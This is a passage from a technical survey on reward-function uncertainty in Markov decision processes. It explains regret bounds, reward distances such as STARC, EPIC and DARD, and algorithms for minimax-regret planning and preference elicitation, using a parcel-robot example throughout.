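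For the parcel robot, only the scratch penalty c is uncertain, so the bound is the error in c times the difference in scratches between the two policies. The best policy changes only at the break-even points, c = 2/3 and c = 2, where two policies tie.

| Estimated c | True c | Policy chosen | Best policy | Regret | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Fast | Medium | 0.4 | 0.6 |
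| 2.1 | 1.9 | Slow | Medium | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | Fast | Slow | 12 | 13.6 |

An estimate of 1 when the truth is 1.9 is off by nearly half, but the robot loses no reward because both values lie between the break-even points. An estimate of 0.6 when the truth is 0.8 is much closer, but the break-even point of 2/3 lies between them, so the robot drives fast and earns 6.8 instead of 7.2. Fast and Medium differ by 3 scratches, so the bound on this loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If we knew only that no reward was wrong by more than 0.2, the uniform bound would be 8, which is more than the best policy earns in total.

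The bound of 0.6 exceeds the actual loss of 0.4 by the term we dropped. At c = 0.6, Fast looks better than Medium by 0.2, and the error must exceed this margin before it causes any loss. In general, a policy can tolerate larger errors when it beats every alternative by a wider margin under the estimate.

The tolerance also determines how precisely the manager needs to know c. With a tolerance of 0.5, Medium is good enough for any c from 0.5 to 2.5, which is half of the original interval. The manager would only need to be confident that a scratch offsets the value of at least half a delivery and at most two and a half.

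The sharper bound's practical drawback is that it depends on g, the best policy for a reward that nobody knows yet. The bound shows which errors matter, but to give a guarantee, a program must find the worst case over the whole feasible set, which max regret measures.

### Why ordinary distance misleads

Researchers usually test a reward function learned from human data by training a policy on it and scoring that policy on the true reward. According to Gleave and colleagues, this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. The policy can score badly because the training algorithm failed, even if the learned reward is good, or score well because the test didn't expose the learned reward's errors. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The policy correctly goes to A when A is available, so the error only shows when A is unavailable and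 the policy goes to C, which the user likes least.

Comparing the entries of two reward functions directly, for example by taking the square root of the sum of their squared differences, does not reliably show how differently the functions rank policies. Skalse and colleagues give two examples. Multiplying a reward function R by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from R without changing how it ranks policies. And for a tiny positive ε, εR and −εR have almost the same entries but rank all policies in opposite orders.

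Suppose c = 1.5 for the robot, so that R is 1 for a delivery and −1.5 for a scratch. The distance from R to 100R is about 178, and both make Medium the best policy. The distance from 0.01R to −0.01R is only about 0.04, but −0.01R makes Fast the best policy, while 0.01R makes it the worst of the three. This is consistent with the uniform bound, because if the true reward is 0.01R, the regret from choosing Fast is also tiny in those units.

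Fixing the value of a delivery at 1, as in our example, rules out both cases, but not potential shaping, which can add large numbers to a reward function without affecting any policy's regret. A reward function learned from people's comparisons usually has no such fixed value.

### The STARC distance

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions that Skalse and colleagues designed to ignore exactly those changes to a reward that do not affect how it ranks policies. Calculating a STARC distance takes three steps.

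1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Normalise. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes positive scaling. A reward function that has become zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure. Take an ordinary distance between the two results.

Canonicalising is the hardest step to picture. One way to do it starts from any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and calculates V(s), the value of following that policy from each state s. The new reward for taking action a in state s is then

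average over s′ of [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging over the next states, so it does not change the ranking of policies. It also undoes any earlier shaping. If a designer had given the lift a potential of 0.5, V at the lift would be 0.5 lower, and the formula would exactly cancel the shaping. A program can estimate V by running the fixed policy, so it does not need the transition probabilities.

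After the first two steps, R and 100R are identical, so their distance is 0, while εR and −εR are as far apart as two reward functions can be. More generally, the distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

To show that values above 0 are also meaningful, Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance limits worst-case regret from both sides. Suppose somebody replaces one policy with another that the estimate rates at least as highly. The value lost under the true reward is then at most

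U × (value of the best policy − value of the worst) × distance

where the constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC but not on the reward functions. The proof applies the argument for the uniform bound to the standardised rewards. For the lower limit, there is always some such replacement that loses at least L times the same product, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret. It follows that any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

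The theorems prove that U and L exist but do not give their values, so a designer cannot use them to convert a distance of, say, 0.1 into a regret. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) offers a rough guide for a version of the distance scaled from 0 to 1, where a distance near 0 means that two reward functions rank policies in nearly the same order and a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. Almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a learned reward at a distance of 0.45 from the true one may be little better than a random one.

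The regret in these theorems is also stricter than the regret that matters for elicitation. When c is estimated at 1 but is really 1.9, Fast and Slow are tied at 6 under the estimate, so replacing Slow with Fast looks harmless. In truth Fast is worth only 2.4, and the loss of 3.6 is almost the entire gap of 3.7 between the best policy and the worst. When c is estimated at 0.6 but is really 0.8, the largest loss of this kind is 0.5 out of a gap of 1.2. The estimate of 1 is therefore much worse by STARC's standard, yet it is the only one of the two that causes no loss for a planner that finds the best policy under its estimate.

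STARC's standard makes sense for learning algorithms, which may stop before they reach the best policy and so depend on how the reward ranks the other policies. A program that solves the planning problem exactly can tolerate more error in the reward, because its result depends only on which policy ranks first. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

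### EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances remove scaling and potential shaping but not redistribution. One is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It removes shaping by averaging rewards over independently drawn states and actions, then measures how strongly the two adjusted rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions. Because the calculation doesn't use transition probabilities, its results can carry over to untested environments. In one small grid world, for instance, two reward functions lead to the same best route if the robot always moves as intended, but to different routes if the floor is slippery. EPIC gives them a distance of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a test on the dry floor alone would suggest that they are equivalent.

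Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖r‖ · EPIC distance/(1 − γ)

Here ‖r‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards, and K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. If every transition gets equal weight, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For Regan and Boutilier's problem with 90 states and 10 actions, K can therefore reach 81,000, which at γ = 0.95 makes the multiplier in front of ‖r‖ and the distance about 26 million. The bound shows that regret goes to 0 as the distance does, but it is far too loose to certify a policy in a problem of that size.

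Coverage matters in practice too. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to make their own method, EPIC, give a misleading result. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. When the transitions came from random movement, Mirage had an EPIC distance of 0.017 from the true reward, less than half that of a reward function learned from labelled examples. But the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while the one trained on the learned reward scored −5.5. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 when the data included both random and expert movement, because some of the paths then reached the spot.

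Mirage is consistent with the claim that errors in unvisited places are harmless, because that claim covers only places that neither the chosen policy nor the best policy visits. An error that makes a place look attractive will draw the optimised policy there, even if the place is rare in the data.

EPIC's averaging also includes transitions that cannot happen. A household robot's training data contains no examples of it teleporting across a room, so the learned reward for that event is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, which uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to realistic transitions. In a simulated robot-arm task, they compared a reward function learned from labels with one learned from preferences. The policy trained on the label-based reward scored 82.3, and the one trained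 on the preference-based reward scored 32.8. EPIC rated the preference-based reward as slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly rated the label-based reward as closer. They also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, which is common in robotics with short time steps.

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no proven bound on regret and that impossible transitions can still affect it. In their example, three states follow one another in a circle whatever the agent does. DARD still assigns a positive distance to two reward functions that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones.

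### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures of the distance between reward functions, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions on randomly generated MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They checked how closely each measure tracked the regret of optimal policies. The table shows the original forms of EPIC and DARD alongside a STARC distance that uses the same formula for size and distance.

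| Distance | Ignores redistribution | Proven limits on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Upper only | 0.778 |
| DARD | No | None | 0.782 |
| STARC | Yes | Upper and lower | 0.856 |

STARC's method of canonicalising beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations with other choices of size and distance, but those choices also mattered. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one combination with EPIC's method lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. STARC's advantage over EPIC and DARD is consistent but moderate, and random MDPs may not resemble the problems people care about.

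The distance is harder to estimate in a larger environment. In the same simulated robot-arm task, this time with hand-written rewards, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The distance should be 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, so they can rank candidate reward functions, but a designer could not use them to decide whether one is good enough. Skalse and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too high because the method adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance.

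*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops a distance between reward functions for cases where the available samples cover only a few of the possible transitions, and derives a regret bound for it.

All of these methods need a reference reward to measure from. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for cases where the data include the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers without a true reward could compare learned reward functions and place more trust in those that agree. However, reward functions learned from the same flawed data could agree and all be wrong. The robot's manager has only an interval for c, so there is no complete reward function to compare.

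## Computing the worst-case loss from a partial specification

Finding Medium by hand was easy because the parcel robot has one unknown reward, and regret on an interval is highest at one of its two ends. With 20 unknown rewards, the interval becomes a box with about a million corners. The box for Regan and Boutilier's server problem, which has 900 rewards, has far more corners than any computer could list. The calculation also has to be quick, because a program that interviews someone may need to repeat it after every answer.

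### One reward function for the whole run

Written out in full, the program has to solve

min over f in F of max over g in F of max over r in R of (g − f) · r

The usual tool for MDPs is dynamic programming, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on, treating each step as a separate problem. Regan and Boutilier argue that this fails for minimax regret because it lets the adversary pick a new reward function at every step. The manager has only one true value of c, so the adversary must commit to one value for the whole run.

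Suppose the robot has to cross two corridors, and hurrying through either one gains the equivalent of 2 deliveries but causes one scratch. Without discounting, hurrying is then worth 2 − c per corridor. If the robot hurries through only the first corridor, it loses 2 by going slowly in the second when c is 0, and loses 2 by hurrying in the first when c is 4. The policy's max regret is therefore 2. A step-by-step calculation instead gives 4, because it sets c to 4 in the first corridor and to 0 in the second. It also gives 4 for hurrying in both corridors and for hurrying in neither, so it doesn't show that hurrying in only one halves the worst-case loss.

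### Adding constraints as they are needed

Regan and Boutilier instead rewrite the problem as a minimisation:

minimise δ, subject to (g − f) · r ≤ δ for every g in F and every r in R

Here f must also satisfy the linear equations for visit frequencies. Each pair of a reward r and a rival policy g contributes one linear constraint on f. There are infinitely many such pairs, but the only ones that can matter are those where r is a corner of the feasible set and g is the best policy for r. Even these are usually too many to list, so the program starts with few or none and adds others as needed. This technique is called constraint generation, and the version here follows a method Benders published in 1962. It repeats three steps.

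1. Solve the master problem, a linear program that finds the policy f with the smallest δ under the constraints collected so far.
2. Solve the subproblem, which computes the max regret of f over the whole feasible set. The solution includes the reward at which f loses the most and the best policy for that reward.
3. If the max regret equals δ, stop. Otherwise add the constraint for that reward and policy, and go back to the first step.

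For the parcel robot, the program needs three rounds.

| Round | Policy from the master | δ | Worst c | Best policy at that c | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 0 | 4 | Slow | 12 |
| 2 | Slow | 0 | 0 | Fast | 4 |
| 3 | Medium | 2 | 0 or 4 | Fast or Slow | 2 |

The master has no constraints at first, so it can start with any policy, and here it starts with Fast. The subproblem finds that Fast's loss is largest at c = 4, where Slow earns 6 and Fast earns −6. The first constraint requires 6 minus the value of f at c = 4 to be at most δ. Slow satisfies it with δ = 0, so the master selects Slow. The worst case for Slow is c = 0, where Fast earns 10 and Slow earns 6. The second constraint requires 10 minus the value of f at c = 0 to be at most δ. No mixture of the three policies brings both losses below 2, so the master selects Medium with δ = 2. The subproblem finds that Medium's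 worst-case loss is also 2, so the program stops. This proves that Medium has the smallest max regret, although the program has used only two values of c.

Each round gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimax regret. The master uses only some of the constraints, so δ is never above the minimax regret, and the max regret of any actual policy is never below it. After the second round, for example, the minimax regret must lie between 0 and 4. The program can stop as soon as it has a policy whose max regret is within the manager's tolerance, without finding the best one. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds, and the program needed relatively few constraints.

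### Finding the worst reward

The master problem is only slightly harder than planning with a known reward. Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem, whose objective multiplies two unknowns, r and g.

One shortcut, which can underestimate the worst-case loss, alternates between two linear programs. The first finds the best policy for a fixed reward, and the second finds the reward that favours that policy most over f. For example, if the robot is using Medium and the search starts at c = 1, the best policy is Medium itself. Medium's loss relative to itself is 0 for every value of c, so the search ends with a loss of 0 when the correct answer is 2.

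Regan and Boutilier's exact method describes the rival policy through its values. Let V(s) be the best value obtainable from state s onwards, Q(s, a) the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and α(s) the probability of starting in s. The subproblem is then

maximise Σ α(s) · V(s) − f · r

subject to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a) · (1 − I(s, a))

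Σ_a I(s, a) = 1, with each I(s, a) either 0 or 1

Ar ≤ b

Each I(s, a) is 1 if the rival policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The inequality prevents V(s) from exceeding the value of action a when I(s, a) is 1, and the large constant M(s, a) keeps it from restricting V(s) when I(s, a) is 0. Exactly one I(s, a) is 1 in each state, so V(s) is the value of a single action. To keep M(s, a) as small as possible, the program computes the best value when every reward is at its upper limit and subtracts the value of action a when every reward is at its lower limit.

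This is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has one switch for every state-action pair, and a solver may have to search through many combinations of switches. In the tests, computing time grew faster than the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier concluded that the exact method is feasible only for small MDPs.

Their approximation lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. The resulting V is unreliable because it can include a fraction of M. But the resulting reward function is still in the feasible set, so the method keeps it, discards V, and solves a standard MDP to find the reward's true best value. The loss calculated this way can occur under a feasible reward, though it may not be the largest such loss. In tests on random MDPs, the error in minimax regret was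 well under 10% on average, and the error in max regret did not increase with the number of states. For the server problem, each computation of minimax regret took under 3 seconds.

However, these errors all make a policy look safer than it is, because the adversary misses the worst reward. A program that stops when the approximate worst-case loss falls below the tolerance may therefore stop too early. If the problem is small enough, solving the exact subproblem once for the final policy would remove this risk.

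A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. No known method solves every problem of this class in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes from describing the rewards by inequalities. If the manager could instead give a short list of every possible reward function, the program could solve the MDP for each one, write one constraint for each, and then solve a single linear program.

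### Policies that could be optimal

The adversary only needs to consider rival policies that are best for some feasible reward, and such policies are nondominated. Fast, Medium and Slow are all nondominated for c between 0 and 4, but the earlier policy worth 9 − 3c is dominated because another policy beats it at every c.

A program that has a list of all the nondominated policies no longer needs the switches. For each policy g on the list, it solves a small linear program to find the reward that gives g the greatest advantage over f. The largest of these advantages is f's max regret. This is the same calculation as the earlier table of pairwise figures for the robot, done one row at a time. On random MDPs with three to seven states, Regan and Boutilier's new version of constraint generation took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. An earlier proposal by Xu and Mannor puts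 all the nondominated policies into one large linear program, which took more than 100 seconds to solve once there were over 1,000 policies.

To build the list, Regan and Boutilier developed πWitness, an algorithm adapted from a method for partially observable MDPs, in which a system does not know which state it is in. In those problems, a policy's value is linear in the state probabilities, just as it is linear in the rewards here.

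1. Pick any feasible reward, solve the MDP for it, and put the optimal policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list and change it slightly, so that it takes a different action a if the run begins in state s and then continues as before.
3. Use a linear program to look for a feasible reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. Such a reward is a witness that the list is incomplete.
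4. If there is a witness, solve the MDP for that reward and add its optimal policy to the list. Repeat until no change to any listed policy has a witness.

In a fuller model of the robot, with a choice of speed in every corridor, the algorithm might start at c = 1 and list Medium. A version of Medium that hurries through one more corridor would do better at c = 0, so the algorithm would solve the MDP there and add Fast. Regan and Boutilier prove that the search cannot end early, because if the list is missing any nondominated policy, a small change to some listed policy must have a witness. This follows from the standard result that any policy that is not optimal for a reward can be improved by changing a single action.

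πWitness runs in time polynomial in the number of states, actions, constraints and nondominated policies. Minimax regret is therefore tractable for any class of MDPs with few nondominated policies. Their number depends mostly on the reward dimension. Regan and Boutilier tested 20 random 64-state MDPs at each of four reward dimensions.

| Reward dimension | Average number of nondominated policies | Average running time of πWitness |
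|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Adding states had a much smaller effect. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state, the average number of nondominated policies rose from 3.5 with 4 states to 11.3 with 64. Regan and Boutilier call this reward two-dimensional, but by the count used in their other test, it has four dimensions. The 11.3 is then close to the other test's figure of 10.2 for 64 states. The number of nondominated policies also varied widely around the average. At dimension 8, the standard deviation was 5,514, nearly as large as the mean.

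Managers can disagree in new ways when the reward function gains an unknown, but not when the robot merely has to act in another state whose reward depends on the same few unknowns. When every state-action pair has its own independent reward, even the tiny MDPs with three to seven states can have over a thousand nondominated policies. Counting only a few things, such as deliveries and scratches, therefore makes max regret easier to compute, as well as making the reward function easier to ask about.

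In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim build the list faster by replacing πWitness's linear programs with direct use of the condition a reward must meet for a given policy to be optimal.

### Working with an incomplete list

At dimension 8 or above, a program will usually have to make do with some of the nondominated policies. The cost of leaving policies out depends on how much value the list lacks at its worst point. Let V(r) be the best value that any policy achieves under reward r, and Ṽ(r) the best value that a listed policy achieves. The error of the list is

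ε = max over r in R of [V(r) − Ṽ(r)]

This ε is a loss of value, unlike the earlier ε, which was an error in a single reward. Regan and Boutilier prove that when a program restricts the adversary to the listed policies, the minimax regret it computes is too low by at most ε, and the true max regret of the policy it recommends is at most 2ε above the smallest possible.

Suppose the list for the parcel robot contains Fast and Medium but not Slow. The largest gap is at c = 4, where Slow is worth 6 and Medium 4, so ε is 2. The master can still choose Slow, but the adversary can no longer use it as a rival. The program's solution is to choose Fast with probability 1/6 and Medium with probability 5/6, with a computed minimax regret of 5/3. At c = 4, this mixture is worth 7/3, which is 11/3 less than Slow. The mixture's true max regret is therefore more than twice the computed figure, even though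 that figure is only 1/3 below the correct minimax regret of 2.

Leaving out Medium has a smaller effect. The gap is then largest at c = 1, where Medium is worth 7 and the other two are worth 6, so ε is 1. The program still recommends Medium because both rivals that cause its largest losses are on the list.

The second bound can be tightened by dropping the factor of 2. For every reward, V(r) is at most Ṽ(r) + ε, so the true max regret of the recommended policy is at most the computed figure plus ε. In the example this bound is 5/3 + 2 = 11/3, which equals the true max regret. Since the computed figure never exceeds the true minimax regret, the recommended policy's max regret is within ε of the lowest possible. The computed figure plus ε is also the safe number to compare with the manager's tolerance.

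A short list of policies can be very accurate if the program adds the most useful ones first. Regan and Boutilier tested this on random MDPs with six reward dimensions and five actions, having πWitness start from the policies that had improved the list most. With 256 states, 500 policies brought the average error in minimax regret below 2%. Computing these policies took under two hours, but a program needs to do this only once, before elicitation begins. Each computation of minimax regret then took under 0.4 seconds. However, πWitness does not provide a value for ε while it runs. Regan and Boutilier could measure the error only because they had also computed the exact answer.

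### The region-vertex algorithm

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) solves this problem with the nondominated region vertex algorithm. The algorithm divides the feasible set into regions, one for each listed policy, where that policy is the best on the list. Inside a region, Ṽ is the value of a single policy, so it is linear. Since V is convex, V − Ṽ is also convex and is largest at a corner of the region. The algorithm checks every corner, adds to the list the optimal policy for the reward at the corner with the largest gap, and redraws the regions. It repeats this until no gap exceeds a chosen threshold.

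For the robot, the algorithm might start at c = 0 and list Fast, whose region is the whole interval. At the other end, c = 4, Slow beats Fast by 12, so the algorithm adds Slow. The regions of Fast and Slow now meet at c = 1, where Medium beats both by 1. If the threshold is 1 or more, the algorithm stops with two policies. Otherwise it adds Medium and checks the new corners at c = 2/3 and c = 2. There is no gap at either corner, so the list is complete.

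On random MDPs with 128 states, the error fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on the smaller problems, but the gap narrowed as the reward dimension rose from 6 to 8. Its main advantage is that ε is always available, so a program can give the user a valid guarantee at any time.

Questioning the user gives a second way to save time. As answers shrink the feasible set, some policies stop being optimal for any remaining reward. If the manager says that c is at most 1, for instance, Slow can no longer be the best policy, so the program can remove it from the list. The program can replace removed policies with new ones that are optimal for rewards still in the set, which makes the list more accurate without making the calculation take longer. It can do much of this pruning with little computation by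 storing, for each policy, a reward for which that policy is optimal, and keeping the policy as long as that reward remains feasible.

### A test with prompts for people with dementia

Regan and Boutilier tested this on a variant of COACH, a system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The goal is for the person to finish the task as independently as possible. At each moment, the system can wait, give one of several increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. More intrusive prompts are more likely to work, but any prompt is less likely to work after a long delay or an earlier failed prompt. The task had 14 steps, and the model had 3,012 state-action pairs.

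The reward function is the sum of a large reward for completing the task, a small one for each step of progress, a penalty for delay, and a penalty for each kind of prompt. A caregiver would have to supply the 12 unknown numbers in these terms.

Each question in the simulated interview was whether a reward was above or below a given number, and the program chose the questions with the help of the current minimax-regret solution. Regan and Boutilier wanted each computation to take at most one second, which limited the initial list to less than 5% of the nondominated policies. They compared keeping this list throughout the interview with updating it during the ten seconds they allowed for each answer.

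| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to reach 20% of the initial regret bound | Almost 35 | About 12 |
| Final result | Stalled at about 18% after roughly 40 questions | Reached 0 after about 60 questions |

These percentages refer to the guaranteed upper bound on regret, the computed minimax regret plus ε. With the fixed list, the bound stopped falling because policies missing from the list could still be optimal, and further answers could not add them to it. The recommended policy may have had less regret than the bound, but the program could not prove it. With the updated list, the program could prove its policy optimal after about five questions per unknown reward.

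A more direct method might also work for a problem of this size. Twelve unknowns, each with an upper and a lower bound, give a box with only 4,096 corners, so a program could solve the MDP at every corner and write one constraint for each. But each answer about a bound moves half the corners, so the program would have to re-solve about 2,000 MDPs before the next question. A fast computer might manage this, but every additional unknown doubles the work.

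### When the dynamics are uncertain too

All the methods so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. Suppose the manager is also unsure how often Fast scratches the floor, and the discounted total of scratches could be anywhere from 3 to 5. Fast's value is then 10 minus the product of two unknowns, so it is no longer linear in them. The visit frequencies now depend on which model is correct, so a list of policies with fixed frequencies is useless.

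*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) deals with this by sampling. The method draws a number of complete MDPs, each with its own transitions and rewards, giving priority to those whose optimal policies differ, since near-duplicates add little. It then solves a mixed-integer program to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the sample. Because each draw is a whole model, it preserves connections between uncertainties, such as a blocked corridor that changes both a robot's route and its rewards. The tests used 4-by-4 grids.

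They also proposed a substitute that takes less computation. It compares the immediate reward of each action with the largest immediate reward available in the same state and adds up the differences. Dynamic programming can minimise this sum when uncertainties in different states and at different times are independent. But the sum can be a poor guide to actual regret. For example, it would count a loss for a robot that passes up a small reward now to make a delivery later.

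*Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, a 2017 follow-up by Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, measured how far these methods scale on a disaster-rescue problem, where an agent crosses a grid with obstacles in unknown places. With more than 24 states, the mixed-integer program could not get within 5% of the optimum in an hour. A new method, which improves the policy at one time step while holding the others fixed, handled 100 states in about five and a half minutes. It finds only a local optimum, but its policy for 100 states was about as good as the best one the mixed-integer program found in an hour, with a largest regret over 250 test models of 1.41, compared with 1.43.

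Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) returned to dynamic programming in a different form in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. They showed that, for any single model, a policy's regret is the expected sum of the losses from its individual actions, each measured against acting optimally from that state onwards. They stopped the adversary from changing models at every step by making it keep each one for n steps at a time. In the two-corridor example, n = 2 would be enough to give the correct answer. The result is an upper bound on the true max regret. Multiplying n by a whole number never loosens this bound and may tighten it, but the computing time grows exponentially with n.

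Rigter and colleagues state that n = 1 is exact when the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest. This is hard to reconcile with Regan and Boutilier's objection to dynamic programming, and a small example shows that it can fail. Suppose a robot can take a direct route at a cost of 1, or enter a lobby for free and then take the left or right corridor, each of which costs either 1 or 2. Entering the lobby and going left costs at most 2, and every route costs at least 1, so the regret of this plan is at most 1. The step-by-step calculation first sets the cost of both corridors to 2, so entering the lobby adds 1 to the regret. It then sets the right corridor to 1 and keeps the left at 2, so going left adds another 1. The total is 2 because the calculation uses two different costs for the right corridor, though this is still a valid upper bound on the regret.

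In the experiments, larger values of n gave clearly lower regret. The exponential part of the running time does not depend on the number of states, and the method handled a medical problem with 140 states that a mixed-integer solver could not finish in ten minutes. The substitute based on immediate rewards, which needs less computation, did poorly on all three test problems.

The August 2026 paper *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* proves that minimizing the maximum regret exactly is also NP-hard for a finite list of MDPs and deterministic policies. The proof is a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. The policy sets each variable's value in a separate state, and each clause becomes an MDP that gives a reward of 1 if the assignment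 satisfies it. A policy with zero regret in every MDP therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every clause. The MDPs differ only in their transitions, so uncertainty about the dynamics alone makes the problem hard.

The paper's algorithm, KAPS, is a branch-and-bound search. It fixes the action in one state at a time and abandons a branch when even the most optimistic completion would be worse than the best policy found so far. On 13 test problems with a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its policy optimal in nine, compared with three for the mixed-integer program from 2013. The structure of a problem evidently matters more than its size, since KAPS solved one problem with 501 states in 9 seconds but could not finish a 36-state game on a 6 by 6 grid within the limit.

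KAPS can also prepare several policies and let an operator pick one after learning which model is correct. Adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than adding any later one, and in two of the benchmarks it eliminated regret. For the parcel robot, preparing Fast and Slow and choosing between them once c is known limits the loss to 1, half the worst-case loss of Medium alone. This equals ε for a list containing only Fast and Slow, since both measure how much worse the best policy on a short list can be than the best policy overall.

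| Method | What may be uncertain | Largest reported case | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer constraint generation (2009) | Rewards | Small MDPs only | Exact |
| Relaxed subproblem (2009) | Rewards | 90 states, 10 actions, under 3 seconds | Regret may be understated |
| Updated policy list (2011) | Rewards | 3,012 state-action pairs, 12 unknowns, about 1 second per question | Within a known ε |
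| One-step improvement (2017) | Rewards and dynamics | 100 states, 5.5 minutes | Local optimum on a sample |
| n-step dynamic programming (2020) | Costs and dynamics | 140 states in the medical problem | Upper bound on a sample |
| KAPS (2026) | Rewards and dynamics | 501 states, 9 seconds | Exact for listed MDPs, no random choices |

When only the rewards are unknown, the later methods cannot directly replace the earlier ones, because they need a finite list of models, and a list drawn from inside the feasible set can miss the worst cases. Given only c = 1 and c = 3, a solver that allows random choices would recommend Medium and Slow with equal probability and compute a worst loss of 1/2. If scratches do not matter at all, that mixture has a loss of 3. When the dynamics are known, listing the corners of the feasible set avoids this error. If there are too many corners to list, the program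 needs constraint generation to find the ones that matter.

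## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

A program that can compute minimax regret can use it to run an interview. Boutilier and colleagues describe the procedure for one-off decisions, and Regan and Boutilier apply it to MDPs.

1. Compute the minimax regret for the current feasible reward set, and the policy that achieves it.
2. If the minimax regret is within the tolerance, stop and recommend that policy.
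3. Otherwise, ask the person a question.
4. Add the answer to the feasible set as a new constraint, and go back to the first step.

Minimax regret cannot rise during the interview, because each answer only removes reward functions from the set and the program can always keep its earlier policy. How fast regret falls depends on which questions the program asks.

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" Each answer cuts the interval for one reward at b. Answering one is easier than naming a number, and an interviewer can rephrase it as a standard gamble, which only requires comparing two options. If the person isn't sure, the program can record that the reward lies within a small distance of b.

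The robot's reward for a scratch is −c, so asking whether the reward is at least −2 is the same as asking whether c is at most 2. Suppose the true c is 0.8, the tolerance is 0.5, and the program always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval.

| Question | Answer | Range of c | Recommended policy | Minimax regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 to 4 | Medium | 2 | 0 |
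| Is c at most 2? | Yes | 0 to 2 | 1/3 Fast, 2/3 Medium | 4/3 | 0.13 |
| Is c at most 1? | Yes | 0 to 1 | 2/3 Fast, 1/3 Medium | 2/3 | 0.27 |
| Is c at most 0.5? | No | 0.5 to 1 | 1/3 Fast, 2/3 Medium | 1/3 | 0.13 |

The program stops after the third answer, although c could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A manager who dislikes random policies could also install Medium alone, since its max regret of 0.5 on this interval just meets the tolerance.

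### Which reward to ask about

With one unknown reward, the program only has to choose b, the number in the question, but with many it also has to choose which reward to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing the reward. Under both, b is the midpoint of that reward's interval, so either answer halves the interval.

The simpler rule is to halve the largest gap. If Δ(s, a) is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on r(s, a), the program asks about the state-action pair with the largest Δ(s, a). The current-solution rule also takes account of how often the relevant policies visit each pair. Let f be the visit frequencies of the policy that currently minimises max regret, and g those of the adversary's policy. The program asks about the pair with the largest value of

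max{f(s, a) · Δ(s, a), g(s, a) · Δ(s, a)}

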